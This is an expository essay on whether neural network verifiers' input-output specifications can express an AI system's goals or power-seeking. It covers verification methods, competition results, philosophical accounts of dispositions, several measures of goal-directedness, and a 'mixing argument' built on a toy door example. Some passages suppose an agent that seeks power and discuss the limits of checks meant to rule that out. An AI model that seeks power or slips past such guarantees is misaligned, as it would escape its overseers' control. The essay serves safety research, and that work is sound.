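# Can an AI system's goals and power-seeking be captured by constraints on its inputs and outputs?

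## What do neural network verifiers check, and what is a disposition?

Neural network verification is the field of computer science that proves mathematical statements about how trained neural networks behave. A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the readings of some sensors, into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the coefficients of that arithmetic (the network's parameters), and since no programmer wrote them, nobody can work out how the network behaves by reading its code. Engineers can test the network, but each test covers a single input. A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a statement holds for every input in some region.

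Some AI safety researchers hope for broader guarantees, for instance that an AI system does not pursue a harmful goal or try to gain power. They disagree about whether the kind of statement verifiers prove could express such a guarantee. The answer depends on what verifiers prove and on what sort of property a goal is. The obvious suggestion is that a goal is a disposition, a property that consists in what a thing would do under stated conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur.

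### The input-output specification

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the verifier's task, for a network $f$ and a set of admissible inputs $\mathcal{X}$, as

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{X}:\ \psi(f(x))$$

An input-output specification requires that for every input $x$ in a region $\mathcal{X}$, the output $f(x)$ has the property $\psi$. It consists of a region of inputs and, for each input in it, a set in which the output must lie. Once someone has proved the specification, $\mathcal{X}$ is a verified region. A single input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lacks this property is a counterexample and refutes the specification.

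The property that researchers study most is local robustness. An image classifier is locally robust around a photograph it labels correctly if it gives the same label to every picture made by changing each pixel value by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$.

The classic case of neural network verification outside image recognition is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. Five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft, five outputs score five possible advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten specifications requires, roughly, that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Four of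 the ten apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. When researchers first attempted them, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per check. They produced 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, so the networks fail about a quarter of the checks.

A verifier needs the input region and the output set specified as numbers. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Talking with Verifiers* that current tools accept only low-level constraints on raw inputs and outputs. For example, a classifier should recognise a bird even when something covers its beak, but the beak is in a different place in each photograph, so no fixed set of pixels represents it. They use a language model and an object detector to translate the requirement from ordinary language into pixel coordinates, one photograph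 at a time, and then run an unchanged verifier. In their trials, the best single setting of the detector found the right object 55% of the time. Any resulting proof applies only to the chosen pixels, even if they don't show the beak.

### How a verifier reaches a proof

Many of the networks in these benchmarks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each of these neurons adds up its weighted inputs to get a number $a$ and outputs $b = \max(a, 0)$. It has two modes, outputting 0 if $a$ is negative and $a$ otherwise. If every neuron's mode is fixed, the network computes only linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily. But 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations of modes.

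SMT solving (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) hands the problem to a general-purpose logic engine. The tool writes the network as equations and either-or conditions, adds the input region, adds the negation of the demand on the output, and asks for numbers that satisfy everything together. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the specification holds. Mixed-integer programming instead turns each either-or into a switch $z$ that must equal 0 or 1. Where $a$ lies between some $l < 0$ and some $u > 0$, the inequalities

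$$b \ge a,\quad b \ge 0,\quad b \le u z,\quad b \le a - l(1-z)$$

force $b$ to equal $\max(a,0)$, and an optimiser then looks for the input in the region at which the demand comes closest to failing.

The best-performing tools of 2026 use branch-and-bound. They quickly compute an overestimate of the outputs that a region of inputs can produce, and subdivide the region only where the overestimate is too loose to show whether the property holds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example of this looseness. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −1 to 1, let $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and let the output be $y_1 + y_2$. The output equals $2x_1$, so it lies between −2 and 2. Tracking only intervals gives a range of −2 to 2 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$, and then −4 to 4 for the output, because it ignores that $y_1$ and $y_2$ depend on the same inputs.

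Now suppose the specification says the output never exceeds 3. This is true, but the interval method cannot confirm it until we split the region in two at $x_2 = 0$. Where $x_2$ is positive, $y_1$ is at most 2 and $y_2$ is at most 1; where it is negative, these limits swap. The sum is at most 3 on both halves, so the specification holds on the whole region. Real tools also track linear relations between neurons, which makes the bounds much tighter, and they can split on the two modes of a neuron as well as on the inputs.

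A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known complete method can take time exponential in the number of neurons. Tools therefore usually handle large networks by staying sound and giving up completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out, and they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose.

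The size of network that verifiers can handle depends on the architecture and the input region as much as on the parameter count. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 specifications for VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But it proved only 123 of 200, with 100 seconds for each, on two vision transformers, which have just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and use the same architecture as today's language models. The benchmark's designers had removed the easy cases, so this figure is lower than it would be for a random sample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is somewhat suspect, because the designers had also removed most cases with counterexamples, so wrong answers of "proved" would go unnoticed, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

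Text makes verification harder in a different way, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces there are about $10^{47}$ strings of length ten, and a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, query a number of strings proportional to that total. Proving a claim about every input is feasible only when a compact rule, such as a grammar, describes the inputs. Results so far are modest. At the scale of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a verified result for one skill, closing a quotation mark. The proof concerns a component that the researchers built, not the model's original mechanism, and it covers only a declared set of prompts. The researchers found a counterexample outside that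 set.

### Policies and environments

A collision-avoidance network gives advice repeatedly, and each piece of advice affects the situation in which it gives the next. The usual terms for describing this come from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice.

A state is a description of the situation at one moment. For two aircraft, it might be their positions, headings and speeds. An environment model formally describes which states exist and how actions lead from one to another, usually with a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A Markov model assumes that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each observation or state. When a policy acts in an environment, it produces a trajectory, which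 is a sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ of states and actions.

To turn this into a decision problem one adds a reward function $R$, which assigns numbers to states or transitions and serves to represent a goal, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The value of a trajectory is then

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10, or 9 if the rewards start one step later. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted total. The Markov decision process consists of the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and discount factor.

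A policy and an environment model form a closed loop when each feeds the other. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a distinction between open-loop and closed-loop verification. Open-loop verification concerns the set of outputs a network can produce, as do the specifications above. Closed-loop verification concerns what happens when the network steers something, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over a period of time. Engineers have long verified ordinary systems using a model of the environment and a specification for the system and environment combined. In an older survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues say they think the combination is often easier to specify. They doubt that anyone can write a formal specification of "recognises a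 pedestrian", but "whenever the car is moving, every obstacle is more than a distance $\Delta$ away" can be written in one line.

### Dispositions

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Its fragility has to do with what it would do if dropped, not with any event in its history. Philosophers call properties of this kind, which include solubility and flammability, dispositions.

The most obvious definition of a disposition is the simple conditional analysis. A thing is disposed to respond in manner $M$ to circumstances $C$ if and only if it would respond in manner $M$ were $C$ to occur. So the glass is fragile if and only if it would break if dropped. This explains a slightly mysterious property with an ordinary if-then statement, and it works for the glass on the shelf.

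The analysis fails for a glass packed tightly in a box of foam. The glass would survive if the box were dropped, so the conditional is false, and the analysis implies that the glass is not fragile. But the foam doesn't change the glass itself, and people pack glasses this way because they are fragile.

A defender of the analysis can amend the condition to "if dropped without packing", but must then also exclude cases where the glass lands on thick carpet or someone catches it. Adding "in normal conditions" doesn't specify which cases to exclude. Other philosophers conclude that a disposition is a real feature of the object and that the conditional is only a fallible sign of it. The dispute is unresolved. On either view, a glass that survives a drop in its box is no evidence against its fragility, and anyone who claims to have tested for fragility has to state the test conditions.

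Goal pursuit seems similar. Two people walk to the station every morning, one to catch a train and the other for exercise. On most days their walks look the same. If the usual road is closed, the first will look for another way to the station, while the second may be just as happy to walk in the park. Catching the train is a goal because of how the walker would adjust to such changes, including ones that never happen. Goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour, is therefore hard to determine from a record of what the system did.

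Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, whether or not the agent uses that ability. Power-seeking means choosing actions that lead to states of greater power. An agent with no route to greater power cannot choose one, so it will not seek power even if it is disposed to, just as a fragile glass does not break while it is well packed.

A goal may well be an internal state, a pattern in the network that represents an outcome and causes behaviour. This resembles the view that fragility is a real feature of the glass. But until someone can reliably find and read that pattern, the evidence for a goal still consists largely of what the system does, or would do, under various conditions.

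An input-output specification covers inputs that nobody will ever supply, so it already describes what a network would do in circumstances that may never arise. In that sense, a proof of local robustness is a proof about a disposition. The condition in a specification is a single list of numbers at the network's input, whereas the condition for a goal or for power-seeking is a situation with several possible courses of action, other parties who can act, and consequences that arrive many steps later.

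### The door example

A small environment is enough to show the difference. It has six places: the Hub, Off, Store, the Corridor, Server 1 and Server 2. Before the agent moves, an operator locks or opens the door to the Corridor, and the door stays that way. The agent starts at the Hub, where it can see whether the door is open. It can move to Off or Store, or to the Corridor if the door is open. From the Corridor it moves to Server 1 or Server 2. Once it reaches Off, Store, Server 1 or Server 2, it stays there. Every move succeeds.

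Policy 1 always chooses Store. Policy 2 chooses Store when the door is locked; when the door is open it chooses Corridor and then Server 1. These are the trajectories:

| Door | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Hub → Store | Hub → Store |
| Open | Hub → Store | Hub → Corridor → Server 1 |

Strictly, a policy must also specify an action in the Corridor. The example leaves this blank for Policy 1, which never reaches the Corridor from the Hub, so the choice would not affect any trajectory in the table.

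If the operator never opens the door, the two policies produce identical records. They differ only in what Policy 2 would do if the door were open. This is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody drops.

The example doesn't specify a reward function, and many are possible. For instance, the reward could be 1 for each step spent in Store or Server 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the door open. Policy 1 reaches Store after one step and collects a total discounted reward of 9. Policy 2 reaches Server 1 a step later and collects 8.1, so going down the Corridor is slightly suboptimal under this reward function.

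## What makes behaviour goal-directed?

Policy 2 in the door example goes to Server 1 whenever the operator opens the door. A rule with three entries produces the same moves, so the policy need not want to get there, even if it seems to. Similarly, a ball always rolls to the bottom of a bowl without wanting to be there. Accounts of goal-directedness try to distinguish systems that pursue an outcome from those that merely reach it reliably. They disagree about what to compare a system with and how many situations the comparison must cover. The range of situations matters for verification because an input-output specification covers only a region of inputs.

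### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes several strategies for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act on them. For Dennett, a system has goals to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance.

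*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, the paper uses the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of that network is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal. The network is purely reactive, yet it plays at a high level even without searching ahead.

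Dennett's intentional stance ascribes beliefs and desires to a system on the basis of its behaviour and circumstances, so he is not a behaviourist, someone who thinks science can do without mental states. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* makes this point in defence of a behavioural account of goals. It also concedes that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its internals, since there may be no other tractable way to find out what the system will do.

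The intentional stance works best when we already know something about an agent's goals or beliefs. We can guess what a dog wants, so we can infer what it believes from how it behaves around unattended food. With language models, researchers are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this leaves the attribution very underdetermined.

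### Behaviour and mechanism

On a behavioural account, a system has a goal if attributing one to it predicts what it does. On a mechanistic account, a system is goal-directed if it contains a goal and a process that pursues it. The essay *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* explains the distinction with an analogy from computer science.

A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string of symbols, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and symbol determine the next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts the string if any route ends in an accepting state. For every nondeterministic automaton there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, though it may need far more states. For example, to accept the strings whose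 tenth symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 11 states and a deterministic one needs 1,024.

Nondeterminism is not a property of a machine's input-output mapping. One can still call a machine "behaviourally" nondeterministic if a nondeterministic description of what it does is simpler than a deterministic one, and "mechanistically" nondeterministic if its internal structure has that form. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one can be behaviourally but not mechanistically nondeterministic.

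Two equivalent automata give the same output on every input, so any input-output specification that holds for one holds for the other, however large the region of inputs it covers. If goal-directedness depends on mechanism, so that one automaton could be goal-directed and the other not, then no input-output specification can express goal-directedness.

The essay's other, less clear-cut example is a maze-solver that might rely on good rules of thumb or on a systematic search, and could behave the same either way. A commenter objected that the two would behave alike only in the mazes somebody has tried. If the commenter is right, a specification could separate them, provided that its region included a maze where they differ. The essay makes the still unproved conjecture that, for complicated enough goals and diverse enough environments, systems that behave in a goal-directed way will also have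 a goal represented inside them.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They use a utility function $U$, which, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes. A policy is goal-directed towards $U$ to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising $U$" predicts its actions better than chance.

The hypothesis has to make predictions about imperfect agents too. So for every level of expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the most random policy that attains exactly that level. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) This assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. From this set, $\Pi_U$, they pick the policy that best predicts the real one, and they subtract the score of a uniform guess:

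$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions $D$, where $o_D$ is what the agent observes when it makes the decision and $|D|$ is the number of options. The average $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is over the situations the real policy $\pi$ reaches. In a Markov decision process, the set $\Pi_U$ has a single parameter, the rationality $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the predicted agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows its behaviour gets closer to optimal.

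Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The best-fitting prediction has $\beta = \ln 2$ and gives the same probability, 0.8, of going towards the cheese. Its average log-probability is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, against $\ln \frac{1}{2} = -0.69$ for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$, the maximum for a choice between two options. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they take the score to measure how unlikely the policy's results on $U$ are to be an accident.

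They prove that rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. The score is zero if the policy acts at random or if the agent's actions cannot affect $U$, and it is highest for a policy that is uniquely optimal (or uniquely the worst). They also prove that if every causal path from the agent's decisions to a distant outcome runs through some nearer variables, the policy scores at least as high for the nearer variables as for the distant outcome. An agent that is goal-directed towards an outcome next week must therefore also be goal-directed towards the variables tomorrow through which it affects that outcome, so evidence of a distant goal should show up early.

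In the door example, let ending in Server 1 be worth 1 and ending anywhere else 0. When the door is open, this goal predicts both of Policy 2's moves with certainty, while a uniform guess gets the first move right one time in three and the second one time in two. The score is therefore $\ln 6$, or 1.79. When the door is locked, the agent cannot reach Server 1, and the score is 0. If the operator opens the door on a fraction $q$ of occasions, the score is $1.79q$, or 0.18 if the door is open one time in ten. The score changes even though Policy 2 stays the same, so it describes the closed loop of policy and environment.

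MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores if they differ only in their first move but that move leads them to different parts of the environment. Computing the measure also requires running other policies in the environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. They expect the measure may be intractable to compute in large problems.

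Their own experiments were small and used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along one edge, and wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards the cliff. As they made a policy more random, its goal-directedness score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 to below 0.01. When they instead specified no goal and searched for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy, the score fell from 26.1 to 0.09.

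In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region. The optimal policy's goal-directedness score for the true reward was 37.8 with one goal square and 16.8 with three. A larger region is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for it. The score with the goal unspecified stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better. With one goal square, this score was 34.3, although a search over all goals should score at least as high as the true reward's 37.8. This is probably because the search can get stuck, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound.

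### Every policy is optimal for something

If any goal is allowed, then every behaviour serves some goal perfectly. For any deterministic policy, we can define a reward of 1 for each action that matches what the policy would do and 0 for any other action. The policy is the unique optimum for this reward, so "there is some goal this system is optimising" is true even of a stone. Likewise, a language model scores the maximum on the goal of producing the text that it outputs, which reveals nothing about the model.

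Any useful account must therefore restrict which goals count. MacDermott and colleagues do this by defining goals over variables such as the places an agent visits, and not over its own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

How much the restriction rules out depends on which variables goals may refer to. In the door example, a deterministic policy ends in Off or Store when the door is locked and in one of four places when it is open, which makes eight patterns. Six of them fit some ranking of the four places. The other two, "Off when locked, Store when open" and the reverse, fit none, because Off and Store are available in both cases and the agent's preference between them flips. So the claim that a policy has some goal over places rules out two patterns. But if goals may also refer to the door, "Off when locked, Store when open" is a goal like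 any other, and all eight patterns fit. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, in which a policy pursues something left out of the variables and its score is misleadingly low.

Orseau and colleagues let goals compete with a simpler kind of explanation. They describe a system either as an agent, which optimises some utility function with occasional mistakes, or as a device, which maps what it senses directly to what it does. Each description gives a probability for the observed trajectory, averaged over all agents or all devices. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

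$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trajectory}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the trajectory on the agent description and $M_d$ its probability on the device description. A far-fetched goal gains little here, because it shares its weight with many others and a device may predict the same moves more cheaply.

They tried this in a grid with four coloured balloons as the only possible goals. The devices chose their next move from their last move and the contents of the square ahead. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative log-probability (lower is better) was 11.3 under the agent description and 18.2 under the device description, so the device description had a probability of about one in a thousand. A system that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device, with 18.0 for the device description and 37.5 for the agent description. A system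 that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of the 36 it needed, still counted as an agent. A system that turned whenever it met a wall counted as a device, even though one might describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

Whether a system is classed as an agent or a device depends on the prior weights. Orseau and colleagues note that if the device class contains every program, it also contains programs that imitate agents, so the device description is never much worse than the agent description. If the prior penalises devices for computing time but does not penalise agents for planning, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest penalising goals more heavily to compensate.

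In a simplified version of the method, applied to the door example, an agent has one of four equally likely goals, one for each end place, and a device follows one of six equally likely fixed rules (three choices at the Hub times two in the Corridor). With the door open, an agent goes to Server 1 with probability 1/4 and a device with probability 1/6, so the probability that Policy 2 is an agent rises from 0.5 to 0.6. For Policy 1 the figures are 1/4 and 1/3, so the probability that it is an agent falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Watching the same moves on more days with the door open doesn't help, because the same goal or the same rule keeps producing them. This supports an objection in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, every description of it is already short, so a goal cannot make the description much shorter.

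*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) counts goals instead of looking for the best one. Its measure is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a reward function at random and taking a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting the same policy by drawing policies at random. In the simplified door example, this ratio equals the odds from the Bayesian calculation, 1.5 for Policy 2 and 0.75 for Policy 1. A policy that is optimal only for a reward tailored to its own actions gets a low ratio, because such rewards are a tiny share of all rewards. Xu and Rivera also draw sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few places, because these are simpler to specify and favour policies that look further ahead.

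They train a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy and convert its estimate into the ratio, rather than calculating the probabilities directly. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether the policy stayed in one state by looping back to it, followed by how many other states were within reach along its path. Policies that kept moving and kept more states within reach looked more goal-directed. But the classifier couldn't reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for ordinary ones. When the transitions had no particular structure, the optimal policies for 10,000 random rewards were nearly all different, so there was little for a classifier to learn.

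The measure is also a poor test of whether goal-directed systems tend to seek power, because it gives a policy credit for going where many goals can be pursued, which is close to what power-seeking means. Policy 1 always goes to Store, but its ratio is below 1, because going there is best for only one goal in four, while a random rule goes there one time in three. The Corridor is the best first move for two goals in four, and a random rule also takes it one time in three, so a policy gets more credit for going there.

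### Changing what the actions do

A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water. Kenton and colleagues use this example to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method, which relies only on a system's actual behaviour and so may classify the rock as goal-directed. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm does, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

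In another example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, the mouse should switch to going left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

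Further interventions show whether the mouse cares about its position for its own sake. If the experimenters stop its position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, and it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about position only as a means to the cheese. It still responds to changes in the odds of getting the cheese, as long as its moves affect the outcome. Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such tests identifies every decision and every goal correctly, but the assumptions are strong. Every agent must know about every change, respond to it optimally, and never switch its behaviour without a reason. The experimenters must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way.

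This test rules out trivial goals without restricting what a goal can be about. Suppose a system's "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs. It will keep performing them when their effects change, so it fails the test.

The test also excludes many systems that people would ordinarily call goal-directed. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, although the thermostat together with the engineers who design it is one. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which trains policies by reward. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes. Policy 2 is also fixed, so if Server 1 and Server 2 changed places, it would make the same moves as before and arrive at the wrong server.

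On this definition, the frozen networks that verifiers check are usually not agents, and their goal-directedness belongs largely to the process that made them. However, a network can adapt without any change in its parameters if its input includes information about what has changed, as when a language model reads a description of its new situation. For such a network, the test is how its outputs vary with its inputs, which a verifier could in principle check if someone could list the relevant descriptions.

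Later work has taken up the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for certain decision problems, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment just from how an agent's policy changes under interventions. The reconstruction is exact if the agent adapts optimally.

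MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm needs someone to decide which variables are "mechanisms", such as the ice's slipperiness, and which are ordinary events. The causal model of the mouse contains an agent only if one applies those labels. MacDermott and colleagues also prefer to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. But they concede that their score may not carry over to new situations, and that interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

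### Trying and succeeding

An agent may pursue a goal badly, and a system may be able to achieve goals without having any. Some recent measures cover only the ability to achieve goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as part of its input. It measures how general the agent is by a failure rate, which limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one, and a depth, which limits how complex the goals may be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of their environment. A system could count as highly general under this definition and still have no goal until someone gives it one.

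*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates effort from ability by comparing an agent's performance on a task with what it could have achieved by using all its capabilities:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on the task, $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi_0$ makes no use of the agent's capabilities, and $\pi_c^*$ makes full use of them. An agent that measures blocks badly won't build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it makes full use of its capabilities. A score above 1 means that the evaluators underestimated what the agent could do. The evaluators choose the task, which rules out trivial goals but also means that the measure can't detect a goal nobody thought to test.

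*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures, among other things, the share of trajectories that end at the goal and the share of actions that are optimal in the state where the agent takes them. On its own, neither metric separates an agent's effort from its ability.

The accounts cover quite different ranges:

| Account | What it ranges over |
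|---|---|
| MacDermott and colleagues | Levels of competence for one goal or a class of goals, in the situations the policy meets |
| Orseau and colleagues | All agents and devices in a chosen class, for one observed trajectory |
| Xu and Rivera | Randomly drawn reward functions and policies, in one environment |
| Kenton and colleagues | Changes to how actions affect the world |
| *General agents contain world models* | All goals up to a given depth |

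An input-output specification covers a range of inputs to a fixed network. Applying any of these accounts also requires an environment, a set of goals or a set of possible changes, none of which is part of the network.

### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. They begin with cases in which random behaviour is as good as optimal behaviour. In one, the grid contains no cheese for the mouse to pursue. In another, the cheese becomes a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero when there is no cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence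 of goal-directedness, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because behaviour provides no such evidence when no action makes a difference.

Their objection about other agents is stronger. MacDermott and colleagues' model has one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice race for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and one may move away from the cheese as a bluff. AI systems that deal with people and other AI systems are normally in this kind of situation. Methods for handling it exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

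They argue that looking inside the system does not settle the question either, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for so general a claim, because the networks were simple linear ones and a classifier that uses raw weights may well miss a pattern that shows in a network's activity. Xu and Rivera, whose classifiers used the activity of a language model, could distinguish models trained on sparse signals from models trained on dense ones, although it is uncertain whether that difference amounts to goal-directedness.

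Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and is not a property of the system alone. Dennett's followers could accept most of this, since they hold that having a goal just means that the intentional stance is useful. Safety requires predictions of what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, and a measure that depends on the observer's model can still provide them if the model is good. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without attributing goals. But they acknowledge that people will use AI agents in ways that today's simulations don't include.

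## Can input-output constraints express how a system acts over time?

Whether a policy pursues a goal depends on how its actions in different situations fit together. An input-output specification sets the allowed outputs for each input separately, which limits what it can express even if it covers every possible input and the verifier never fails.

### The mixing argument

Suppose two policies, $f$ and $g$, both satisfy an input-output specification, and a third policy $h$ copies either $f$ or $g$ at each input. Then $h$ also satisfies the specification, because $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ are both in the set allowed at every input $x$ the specification covers.

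In the door example, suppose the door is open and every policy specifies a move for the Corridor, even if following that policy never leads there.

| Policy | At the Hub | In the Corridor | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | Store | Server 1 | Store |
| $g$ | Corridor | Server 2 | Server 2 |
| Mixture | Corridor (from $g$) | Server 1 (from $f$) | Server 1 |

Neither $f$ nor $g$ ends in Server 1, but the mixture does, and it satisfies every input-output specification that both $f$ and $g$ satisfy. So no input-output specification is satisfied by exactly the systems that never end in Server 1.

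With the door open there are six policies (three moves at the Hub times two in the Corridor), and five of them never end in Server 1. Each of the five moves occurs in at least one of these five policies, so a specification that accepts them all must allow every move, and therefore also accepts the sixth policy. A guarantee requires a stronger specification. "Never enter the Corridor" works, but it excludes $g$ and leaves four policies. "Never choose Server 1 in the Corridor" also works, but it excludes $f$ and leaves three.

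$f$ fails only because of a move it never makes, and the agent can still follow every acceptable trajectory if $f$ is excluded. But a verifier would raise a false alarm in this case, reporting a counterexample for a policy that never ends in Server 1.

Input-output constraints have to rule out more acceptable behavior when the agent's input omits part of its past. One requirement in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) is that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Suppose an agent sees its current task but not whether it has already read a file. A policy that reads files and never writes to the network complies, and so does one that writes and never reads. A mixture of the two that reads during one task and writes during the next does not comply, so an input-output specification has to ban reading or writing altogether. If the input includes the agent's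 whole history, as a language model's often does, the specification can express the rule "if the history contains a file read, do not write", because this rule restricts each input separately. But the input region must then contain every history the agent might have, which makes verification much harder.

The same limit applies to random policies. Let $p$ be the probability of entering the Corridor and $q$ the probability of choosing Server 1 there. If the agent may end in Server 1 at most 10% of the time, we need $pq \le 0.1$. However, an input-output specification can only restrict $p$ and $q$ separately. Capping both at 0.31 is enough, since $0.31^2$ is just under 0.1, but this excludes an acceptable policy that always enters the Corridor and chooses Server 1 only 5% of the time.

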